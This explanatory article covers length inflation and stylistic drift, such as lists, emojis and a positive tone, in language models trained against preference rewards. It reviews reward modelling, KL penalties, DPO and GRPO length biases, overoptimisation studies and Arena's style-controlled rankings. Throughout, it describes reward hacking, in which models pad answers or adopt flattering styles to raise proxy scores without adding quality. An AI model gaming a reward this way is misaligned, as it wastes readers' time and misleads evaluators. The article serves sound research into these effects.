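# Length inflation and other side effects of optimising language models for style

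## How preference rewards work, and what counts as an unintended shift

Length inflation is an increase in the length of a language model's answers during training that added substance does not account for. It is the best-studied side effect of training a model to score well with an automatic scorer, which is a common final stage of training. The same process can also make lists, bold type, emojis and a more confident tone spread through a model's answers. The scorer is usually a second neural network, which developers fit to people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers use its scores as a proxy for quality, which nobody can measure directly at the scale that training needs. If longer answers score higher than equally good short ones, training tends to make answers longer, whether or not anybody wanted that.

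Most of this work follows three steps, which Lambert (2025) sets out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first teach a pretrained model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences between answers and use them to fit a reward model, a network that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score higher. The language model being trained is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, and the model at the start of this last step is the reference policy.

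Post-training is partly meant to change a model's style. Lambert gives the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, which supplies the right name and then continues with fragments of web text. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through post-training, replies in two clean sentences. A change in style after training is therefore not, by itself, evidence that something went wrong.

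### From pairs of answers to a score

For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this kind, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The researchers split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers gave 36 pairs. Two contractors agreed on a pair about 73% of the time, so the labels were noisy.

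The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns such labels into scores. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. For each pair, they minimise $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winner, $y_l$ is the loser and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function in the formula above.

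That procedure doesn't take into account why a labeller chose an answer. Suppose that labellers faced with two equally good answers pick the longer one 60% of the time. The best-fitting scores then put the longer answer ahead by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4 points. Although many individual votes go against this mild tendency, the reward model turns it into a consistent bonus that a policy can get on every prompt.

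### Training on the score

In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. An extra network, the value function, estimates the expected score.

Left alone, this process can drift towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference policy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who trained models to summarise Reddit posts, maximised

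$$R = r - \beta\,\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for an answer, $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give that answer, and $\beta$ is the price of moving. The second term is large when the policy gives an answer far more probability than the reference policy did; its average over the policy's own answers, leaving out $\beta$, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence that gives the penalty its name. Stiennon and colleagues name two purposes for it. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those on which the reward model had learnt its scores. Neither purpose has anything to do with length as such.

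Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does not need a value function. The policy writes a group of answers to one question, and training raises the probability of answers that score well relative to the rest of the group. The version in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) keeps a KL penalty. Another version, in *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025), also divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes), so the algorithm itself takes length into account.

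*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that needs no separate reward model. The paper showed that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, which can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the policy. DPO therefore uses $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the score in the Bradley-Terry formula. For a whole answer this score is a sum over tokens, so longer answers contribute more terms. Training on a fixed set of labelled pairs then raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Researchers have no separate reward model to probe, but any length bias in the labels still reaches the policy.

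Best-of-*n* sampling leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy generates *n* answers, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. The selected answers still form a new distribution, whose divergence from the original is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used this formula to put best-of-*n* sampling on the same scale as reinforcement learning. Sixteen samples give about 1.8 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of divergence), and 60,000, the most the paper tested, give about 10.

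### Language models as judges

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often replace them with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score an answer or choose the better of two. The judge may label the pairs used to train a reward model, or it may score the policy's answers directly. The number that training maximises is called the proxy reward, whether it comes from human labels or a judge. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that using a judge replaces one gap between proxy and quality with another, since the target becomes one model's approximation of what people value, including that model's blind spots and linguistic biases. They contrast this with rewards from programs that check a mathematical answer or run tests on code. These checks are harder to influence with a pleasant tone, but they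 cover only the part of an answer that a program can verify.

Judges also do much of the evaluation. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used a panel of 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, to compare models before and after training, and warned that this measure might itself favour length. If the scorer used in training and the judge used afterwards both favour long answers, a policy that has only learnt to pad will appear to have improved by both measures.

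### Paying for style by accident, and on purpose

Stiennon and colleagues wanted their reward model to measure the quality of summaries, and for the most part it did. They asked labellers to improve summaries with minimal edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the improved version higher. The larger of their two models did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of a separate group of people. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people, so the gap grew from about one point to nearly fourteen. The model had an unintended length bias, which is a tendency to rate longer answers higher when their substance is no better.

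Other rewards are meant to favour a style. A developer may want a model that is warm, playful or concise, and may collect preferences or write instructions for a judge with that in mind. These rewards can unintentionally favour other traits too, because examples of the wanted style can differ from the rest in more than style. Lambert's textbook illustrates style with two replies to someone who is panicking about tomorrow's presentation, one blunt and one supportive. Presumably by accident, the supportive reply is also twice as long (48 words against 24) and gives more specific advice, such as picking the one or two points that the audience should remember. A reward model that learnt warmth from pairs like this could as easily have learnt length or specificity, and one would have to vary these separately to find out.

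Whether a shift counts as unintended depends on what the reward was for. If the reward was for quality, longer answers with no added substance are an unintended shift. A reward for warmth is meant to make answers warmer, so the unintended change would be an off-target shift, a change in some feature that the reward was not meant to affect, such as longer answers or more agreement with whatever the user believes. A reward for concision could likewise teach a model to leave out a caveat that the reader needed.

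### Three explanations for longer answers

Answers may grow longer because they say more that is useful. Results from Stiennon and colleagues give this explanation some support. The summaries they obtained through human feedback were longer than those of the starting model, and labellers rated them better on every dimension, especially coverage of the original post. Length accounted for about a third of the summaries' advantage over ordinary supervised training at the larger model size. With length controlled, people still preferred them to human-written summaries roughly 65% of the time.

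Or length itself may raise the reward, as the shortening edits suggest it partly did with this same reward model. Both explanations can apply to the same training run, and probably often do.

The remaining possibility is that the training algorithm lengthens answers regardless of the reward. Singhal and colleagues report that earlier researchers had noticed answers growing longer and largely attributed this to PPO. Singhal and colleagues intervened separately on the preference data, the reward model training and the PPO procedure, and concluded that the reward models were the dominant source. Best-of-*n* provides another check because it has no training algorithm. If the chosen answers are longer than the average sample, the selection by score is responsible.

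An invented example shows why we can't tell these apart by average length alone. Someone asks a model how long to boil an egg, and the model can give one of three answers.

- Brief (7 words): "About ten minutes for a firm yolk."
- Fuller (32 words): "About ten minutes for a firm yolk, or six for a runny one. Lower the egg into water that is already boiling, then cool it under the tap so it stops cooking."
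- Padded (32 words): "Great question! Boiling an egg is simple, but timing matters, because timing decides how the egg turns out. For a firm yolk, about ten minutes is a good time to aim for."

Before training, the policy always or nearly always gives the brief answer. After training, it gives a 32-word answer half the time, which raises its mean length from 7 words to 19.5. Any of three rewards could have caused this increase.

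| What the reward measures | Brief | Fuller | Padded | Source of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful pieces of information | 1 | 4 | 1 | The fuller answer earns more because it says more |
| Words, divided by ten | 0.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 | Either long answer earns more |
| Nothing (a constant) | 1 | 1 | 1 | The algorithm, since length earns nothing |

Reading the answers can help identify which reward caused the change, but only in part. Padding would rule out the first reward, but a rise in fuller answers would not rule out the word-counting one. That reward scores the two long answers equally, so under a KL penalty both should become more common while keeping roughly the ratio they had in the reference policy. If the reference policy seldom pads, training could therefore make the answers more informative even though the reward only counts words.

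The same difficulty limits a sensible-looking method that Singhal and colleagues used. They sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the score had improved within each bin. If most of the improvement disappears, the gain in score accompanied an increase in length. This doesn't show whether the longer answers also had more substance, because long answers in a real data set tend to contain more information and more padding. Separating the two requires holding the substance fixed while changing the length, or measuring the substance some other way.

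### The test

A shift in a style feature is a proxy effect if the score rises with the feature while independently measured quality does not. Under the word-counting reward, padding the egg answer is a proxy effect because it raises the score from 0.7 to 3.2 without telling the reader anything new. The fuller answer's extra length is not a proxy effect, since quality rose too. Growth in length that comes from the algorithm alone is not one either, because the score has not risen with length. That growth may still be length inflation, but fixing the reward would not stop it.

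Gao and colleagues demonstrated the pattern to look for in an experiment that used one large "gold" reward model in place of human judgements, which were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. When they optimised policies against the proxies, with both PPO and best-of-*n*, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was about the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty acted much like stopping training early, though they caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

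In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer models and asked how far a policy can usefully move. In their account, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Ten times as many labels would then support only about 2.3 more nats of movement. Beyond the movement its labels support, a policy can keep changing and its proxy score can keep rising without any gain in gold reward.

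If the gold model used as a stand-in for quality has its own length bias, these experiments treat that bias as part of quality and will not detect a policy that exploits it. Stiennon and colleagues made the comparison using human judgements instead. Light optimisation against an early version of their reward model improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

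Human raters are also imperfect judges of quality. If they tend to prefer longer answers, and the same kind of rater provides both the training labels and the final evaluation, that preference will be mistaken for quality in both. For this purpose, a measure is independent if extra words alone cannot raise it. Error rates, counts of correct and relevant statements, and votes between answers of equal length come close. They still require a judgement about what the reader wanted. Stiennon and colleagues note that the right length for a summary depends on how one trades conciseness against coverage, and someone already cooking an egg may need only one of the four points in a fuller answer.

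## Why theory expects an imperfect reward to change length and style

When training includes a KL penalty, there is an exact formula for the policy it is heading towards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use this formula as the basis of a theory of reward corrections. Among all possible policies, the one with the highest average reward after the KL charge is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

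where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. For each prompt, the training objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the policy from $\pi^*$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

For the egg question, suppose that the reference policy gives the brief answer 96% of the time, the fuller one 3% and the padded one 1%. The word-counting reward scores both long answers 2.5 points higher than the brief one. With $\beta=1$, each becomes $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, times as likely relative to the brief answer, and together they grow from 4% of answers to 34%. Halving $\beta$ raises their share to 86%. The fuller answer remains three times as common as the padded one, so the average number of useful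 pieces of information also rises, from 1.09 to 1.76 at $\beta=1$.

Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can produce different policies, because training depends on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as on the ranking.

### Length and quality in a Gaussian model

Listing every answer only works for toy questions. A common simplification is to describe each answer by a few numerical features, such as length and quality, and to assume that they have a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution under the reference policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, multiplying the Gaussian density by $e^{r/\beta}$ and completing the square in the exponent gives another Gaussian. The spread and correlations stay the same, and the mean of each feature $\phi$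 moves by

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\phi,r)}{\beta}$$

where the covariance is between the feature and the reward across the reference policy's answers. A feature therefore moves if it tends to be higher in high-scoring answers, even if the reward gives it no weight at all.

As an invented example, suppose the reference policy's answers have a mean length of 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, and their quality, on an arbitrary scale, has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Length and quality have a correlation of 0.3 and therefore a covariance of $0.3\times50\times1=15$, so longer answers tend to be slightly better. The proxy reward is quality + 0.01 × length, and $\beta=1$.

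Length then rises by $15+0.01\times2{,}500=40$ tokens, where 2,500 is the variance of length. Rewarding quality alone would add 15 of those tokens, and the reward for length adds the other 25. Quality rises by $1+0.01\times15=1.15$.

With the length term removed from the reward, answers still become 15 tokens longer, and quality rises by 1.00. To hold mean length at 200 tokens, a developer would have to give length a weight of $-0.006$, and quality would then rise by only 0.91. This penalty exactly cancels the part of quality that length predicts, because the slope of quality on length among the original answers is $15/2{,}500=0.006$ per token.

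| Reward | Length, β = 1 | Quality, β = 1 | KL used (nats) | Length at 0.5 nats | Quality at 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality + 0.01 × length | +40 | +1.15 | 0.78 | +32 | +0.92 |
| Quality alone | +15 | +1.00 | 0.50 | +15 | +1.00 |
| Quality − 0.006 × length | 0 | +0.91 | 0.46 | 0 | +0.95 |

So some lengthening is legitimate. A perfect judge of quality would have lengthened these answers by 15 tokens, so more than a third of the 40-token increase is not inflation. The 25 tokens that the length term adds also raise quality by 0.15 in this example, so even they are not pure padding.

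A correction can also reduce quality, but part of the apparent loss in the table arises because the policies moved different distances from where they started. Adding a length term spreads out the rewards, which acts like a lower $\beta$ and moves the policy further. Lamparth and colleagues warn that subtracting a feature from a reward also changes the reward's scale. The last two columns therefore adjust $\beta$ so that all three policies move the same distance. Rewarding quality alone now gives the most quality, as it should, and holding length fixed lowers quality by 0.05 rather than 0.09. Holding length fixed also gives slightly higher quality than rewarding length.

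These losses depend on the sign of the correlation. If long answers in the reference policy had tended to be worse, with a correlation of −0.3, the proxy would have raised quality by only 0.85, and removing its length term would have increased the gain to 1.00. A developer can't tell from the reward alone which case applies, because the correlation is a property of the reference policy's answers.

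The same formula covers style features that nobody rewarded. Suppose that the number of list items in an answer has a standard deviation of 3 and a correlation of 0.4 with length, but no correlation with quality. The proxy then adds 0.6 list items to the average answer, only because longer answers tend to contain more of them. Removing the length term removes this shift too. Penalising length enough to keep the mean at 200 leaves the average answer with about 0.4 fewer list items than before optimisation, an off-target shift caused by the correction itself.

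### When more optimisation makes answers worse

In the Gaussian model, quality keeps rising as $\beta$ falls, and neither quality nor length has a limit. Real answers don't behave like that, and researchers were working out why before reward models became a standard part of language-model training.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent whose reward includes only some of them. The model assumes that the person always prefers more of each attribute and that the attributes compete for limited resources. If the agent keeps optimising until it settles, the attributes missing from its reward end up at their lowest possible values, because any resources spent on them could have gone to rewarded attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also gave conditions under which the person's overall utility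 then falls without limit. For a language model, the missing attribute might be the reader's time, and a reward for coverage and friendliness would give the model no reason to save it.

The competition for resources matters because without it the agent could improve the rewarded attributes and leave the others alone. The theorem also concerns optimisation carried to its limit, whereas a KL penalty stops the policy earlier, possibly at a point where every attribute has improved.

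Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call a pair of rewards hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. They proved that, over the set of all randomised policies, a pair is unhackable only if the two rewards rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because an average reward is a linear function of the answer probabilities, and two linear functions can't always rise together unless they are essentially the same function.

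The egg answers illustrate this. A policy that mixes the brief and fuller answers equally averages 2.5 useful pieces of information and a word score of 1.95. A policy that always pads has a higher word score, 3.2, but gives only one useful piece. Word count is therefore hackable, like almost any proxy. But training on a hackable proxy doesn't necessarily do harm. In the earlier calculation, training on word count made the answers more informative. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking more narrowly, as optimising the proxy in a way that makes the true objective worse. Finding out whether that happens requires tracking how the policy changes during training.

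Later in 2022, Gao and colleagues measured such paths with the gold reward model described earlier. They found that simple curves fitted the gold score well. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves were

$$\text{best-of-}n:\; d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning:}\; d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, different for the two methods. Here $a$ describes how well the proxy works at the start and $b$ how quickly it stops working. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues offered these as empirical fits, and the constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model.

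A small change to the Gaussian example produces the same kind of curve. Suppose that extra words help at first but eventually tire the reader, so that the expected quality of an answer of length $L$ is $0.006(L-200)-0.00002(L-200)^2$. If we reward length alone and gradually lower $\beta$, quality rises until the mean length has grown by 150 tokens, returns to its starting value at 300 extra tokens, and then keeps falling. In terms of KL divergence, the gain is about $0.42d-0.1d^2$, which has exactly the best-of-*n* form and peaks at 4.5 nats. This doesn't mean that the answers from Gao and colleagues' policies were getting longer, because their curves track only total scores.

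The example also shows why early measurements can mislead. A regression on the reference policy's answers would still give a slope of 0.006 in quality per extra token, because those answers are spread evenly around 200 tokens and the curvature cancels out. The harm appears only among answers that the reference policy rarely gives. More generally, as $1/\beta$ increases, average quality changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy under the *current* policy, and it peaks when that covariance reaches zero. Covariances can also change because, according to Wang and colleagues, strong optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that were scarce in the reward model's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score.

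### The length term in DPO

So far the reward has caused all the lengthening, but DPO and GRPO also bring length into their own arithmetic.

DPO scores an answer by adding $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over its tokens. If training has made every token in an answer 1% more likely, a 200-token answer scores about $2\beta$ and a 400-token answer about $4\beta$. If training has made every token 1% less likely, the scores are about $-2\beta$ and $-4\beta$, so the longer answer scores lower. It is therefore not obvious whether the sum favours longer or shorter answers.

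DPO scores an answer by subtracting the reference policy's log-probability from that of the policy being trained. The two policies are identical at the start of training, so every answer scores zero regardless of length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) leaves out this subtraction when it argues that DPO favours short answers. Its reasons are that long answers have lower total log-probabilities, because every token's log-probability is zero or negative, and that the policy has to make every token of a preferred answer likely.

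A model with a single adjustable setting makes the direction clearer. Let a policy stop after each token with probability $p$, so that the log-probability of an answer with $L$ tokens is $(L-1)\log(1-p)+\log p$. When DPO compares a preferred answer of length $L_w$ with a rejected one of length $L_l$, most of this cancels, and the part that training can change is

$$(L_w-L_l)\,\log(1-p)$$

Each pair pushes the stopping probability down if the winner is longer and up if the loser is longer, in proportion to the difference in length. If labellers prefer a 400-token answer to a 200-token one in 60 pairs out of 100, and the reverse in the other 40, the net push is towards longer answers. If the split is 50/50, the pushes cancel at the start of training. In this model, then, any push towards longer or shorter answers comes from the length gap between winners and losers in the labels.

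The gap in the labels may reflect substance or length bias. Some versions of DPO add a length term to the loss to offset this bias. Another method, SimPO, averages over tokens instead of summing. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, averaging reduces the exploitation of length but can make models worse at following instructions, and summing remains more common in production.

### Why GRPO is lenient towards long wrong answers

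GRPO has a different length term, which has been debated much more. It gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the average reward for its group (the answers to the same question), divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO then divides each answer's total by its number of tokens.

Suppose a group contains two right answers, with a reward of 1, and two wrong ones, with a reward of 0. The advantages are +1 and −1. A wrong answer of 200 tokens gets a weight of −0.005 per token, but one of 400 tokens gets only −0.0025. Right answers of the same lengths get +0.005 and +0.0025 per token, so the shorter one is encouraged more strongly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, concluded that GRPO favours short answers when the policy is right and long ones when it is wrong.

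If the right and wrong answers in a group have the same lengths, these effects cancel for any change that lengthens or shortens all answers equally. They don't cancel if the policy can lengthen mainly the answers it will get wrong, such as those to hard questions. They also don't cancel if wrong answers are already longer than right ones, because GRPO then penalises the long wrong answers less than a sum not divided by length would.

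DeepSeek trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Its answers grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues argued that some of the growth might come from the division by length. They also found that the base model already used phrases typical of reflection, such as "wait" and "aha". The trained model used such phrases more often, but answers containing them were not necessarily more accurate.

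Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five also divide the loss by the length of the answer, although PPO's published formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same fixed length and the division is harmless. A comparison of PPO with GRPO can therefore involve two programs that share this length term.

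Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. To test it, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics questions, with no KL penalty. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of length.

Under both methods, answers at first grew longer as rewards rose. When the rewards began to level off, answers kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO restrained the growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers without losing accuracy. A comparison on a version of Llama-3.2-3B with extra mathematical pretraining gave a similar result.

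The early growth in length under both methods suggests that longer working was partly useful, or at least that dividing by length was not the only cause of the growth. The later difference between the methods fits Liu and colleagues' explanation. However, Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, and the second change alters how much each question counts. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the effect of both changes together than for the effect of removing the length division alone.

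### Later tests and disputes

*RL in Name Only* (2025) compared two versions of a simpler fine-tuning method, one using only right answers and the other using both right and wrong answers. The version that included wrong answers produced longer outputs, which is some separate evidence that lenient treatment of long wrong answers drives the growth.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) accepts the mechanism but argues that the length bias matters little in practice for GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers to each update roughly balance. The bias matters more in GSPO, a related algorithm that compares the old and new policies by the likelihood of a whole answer rather than token by token.

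An experiment in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) suggests that the balance depends on the model. It compared GRPO's rule with token averaging, which gives every token in a group equal weight, whichever answer it belongs to. GRPO's rule was unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and wrong answers became much longer than right ones, but training was stable on a model that had already learnt from a reasoning model's long answers.

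Nohara and colleagues attribute the difference to how much answer lengths vary. At the start of training, the standard deviation of length among answers to the same question was 110% of the mean for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 45% for the other model. Dividing by length gives very unequal weights when lengths vary that much.

Token averaging did not keep answers short, however. Qwen3-4B-Base trained without a length penalty averaged over 12,000 tokens per answer and scored 19.5% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The best version with a length penalty scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens. Yet across the policies that Nohara and colleagues trained, longer outputs generally came with a more accurate *most common* answer over repeated attempts, even where the accuracy of single attempts had stopped improving. In policies with longer outputs, the right answer was the most common one on more questions,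 but individual attempts also departed from it more often.

They also tried a method that trains only on the shortest 8 of every 16 answers. They expected shorter outputs, as the method's inventors had reported, but outputs grew longer. They suggest that discarding the long answers also discards the long *wrong* ones, which need to be penalised during training. They did not test this explanation, but it agrees with Liu and colleagues' account of what restrains length.

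A batch-size setting also affected answer length, though the two have no obvious connection. When Nohara and colleagues generated answers to 512 questions at a time and made many small updates from them, answers got shorter and accuracy fell. With one update per batch of 64 questions, answers got longer and accuracy held steady.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Balanced Aggregation* that token averaging has its own length bias. If a group has equally many right and wrong answers, and the right ones average 200 tokens and the wrong ones 400, the wrong answers get twice as much total weight because they contain twice as many tokens. GRPO's rule keeps the two sides balanced but gives each token in a long answer less weight. Huang and colleagues propose averaging over tokens separately for the right and wrong answers, then weighting each average by the number of answers on that side.

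They trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems and concluded that token averaging suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose answers vary more in length, and that GRPO's rule suits Qwen3-1.7B, where the gap between right and wrong answers is larger. But their results were mixed. On one training set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B finished with higher average accuracy under GRPO's rule (34.5% against 33.6%), and on the other, Qwen3-1.7B had a slightly higher peak under token averaging. Most of the differences are a point or two. The experiment measured accuracy and stability, so it doesn't settle which rule makes answers longer. It agrees with Nohara and colleagues' finding that GRPO's rule does worse when lengths vary widely.

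### The size of the effect

None of these formulas can predict how many tokens a real model will gain. In the Gaussian example, the 25 tokens from the reward for length came from an invented weight of 0.01 and $\beta=1$. With a weight of 0.001 the figure would be 2.5 tokens, and with the original weight and $\beta=0.1$ it would be 250. Lamparth and colleagues state that their Gaussian constructions are not meant as empirical models of training on human feedback.

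A researcher could estimate the first step for a real model by sampling answers from the reference policy, scoring them and calculating the covariance between length and score. The covariance would not separate length from useful content, and it would become less reliable as the policy moved. The exact solution also treats each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit learned on one kind of question can spread to others. Real training runs also usually stop before they reach the optimum. For GRPO's division by length, theory doesn't determine the direction of the overall change, because that depends on whether the right or the wrong answers in a particular run are longer.

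## What votes and judge verdicts show about style

In the Gaussian model, the covariance between length and reward determined how much a policy would lengthen its answers. Votes on real answers give a rough idea of how strongly the two are related in practice. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has collected many such votes on its website, where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one.

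The site turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula. Each model gets a single strength $\beta$, whereas a reward model scores each answer separately. The chance that the model on the left wins is $\sigma(\beta_{\text{left}}-\beta_{\text{right}})$, and a logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes. If voters like long answers, a model that writes at length gets a higher strength, and the ranking doesn't show that length is the reason.

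### Adding style to the regression

In August 2024 LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control, a way of estimating how much of a model's score comes from presentation. LMSYS was the research group that ran the site. It added a second set of terms to the formula:

$$P(\text{left wins})=\sigma\big(\beta_{\text{left}}-\beta_{\text{right}}+\gamma_1z_1+\gamma_2z_2+\gamma_3z_3+\gamma_4z_4\big)$$

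The four $z$ values describe how the two answers differ in length (in tokens), headers, bold elements and lists. For length,

$$z_1=\text{normalise}\left(\frac{L_{\text{left}}-L_{\text{right}}}{L_{\text{left}}+L_{\text{right}}}\right)$$

and the other three have the same form. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. The final normalisation puts the four features on a common scale, presumably by dividing each by its standard deviation across votes, though LMSYS doesn't spell this out.

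The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients together, and the style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths. The regression can separate the two because a model's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt. If models win more often when they write the longer answer, the length coefficient goes up.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
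|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has the largest effect of the style features. Leaving it out of the regression more than triples the coefficient for lists, so most of the apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for the longer answers that contain them. Leaving out formatting hardly changes the coefficient for length.

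Take two models of equal strength, one of which answers a prompt in 400 tokens and the other in 250. The relative difference is $150/650$, or 0.23. To go further we need the standard deviation used in the normalisation, which LMSYS doesn't report, so suppose that it is 0.3. The normalised difference is then 0.77, the length term is $0.249\times0.77=0.19$, and the longer answer wins 54.8% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.2 the figure would be 57.1%, and with 0.4 it would be 53.6%. (This assumes equal formatting.)

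That is a small advantage on any one vote. It equals about 33 points on the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and the ordinary regression would add all of them to the rating of the model that writes more.

### Which models moved

Style control changed the middle of the August 2024 ranking more than the top. Some of the larger changes were as follows.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
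|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024 preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |

On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. LMSYS also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but Llama stayed sixth overall and only moved from fourth to third on hard prompts.

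Controlling for formatting alone helped Claude 3 Opus more than controlling for length alone, even though length has the larger coefficient. The coefficients describe the effect of a typical difference between two answers, but a model's change in rank also depends on how unusual its style is. A model that formats much less than its rivals can gain a lot even when the formatting coefficients are small. In the formatting-only regression, those coefficients also include some of the effect of length, as the jump in the list coefficient showed.

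### Emojis and tone

Arena extended the method in 2025 after noticing that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. The extension, Sentiment Control, adds an answer's emoji count and a label for its tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash gives the model's side of each conversation one of five labels, from very negative to very positive, and is told to ignore the mood of the user's messages.

With these features in the regression, Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which has a more neutral style, rose. Meta had customised that version of Maverick for human preference, according to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025). When Arena removed the formatting features and kept only emojis and tone, a positive tone still had a strong positive effect, so it wasn't just a proxy for headers and lists.

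Arena also published simple win rates by tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65% of the time. Arena attributes the success of very negative answers to some users asking for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me", and preferring the model that complies.

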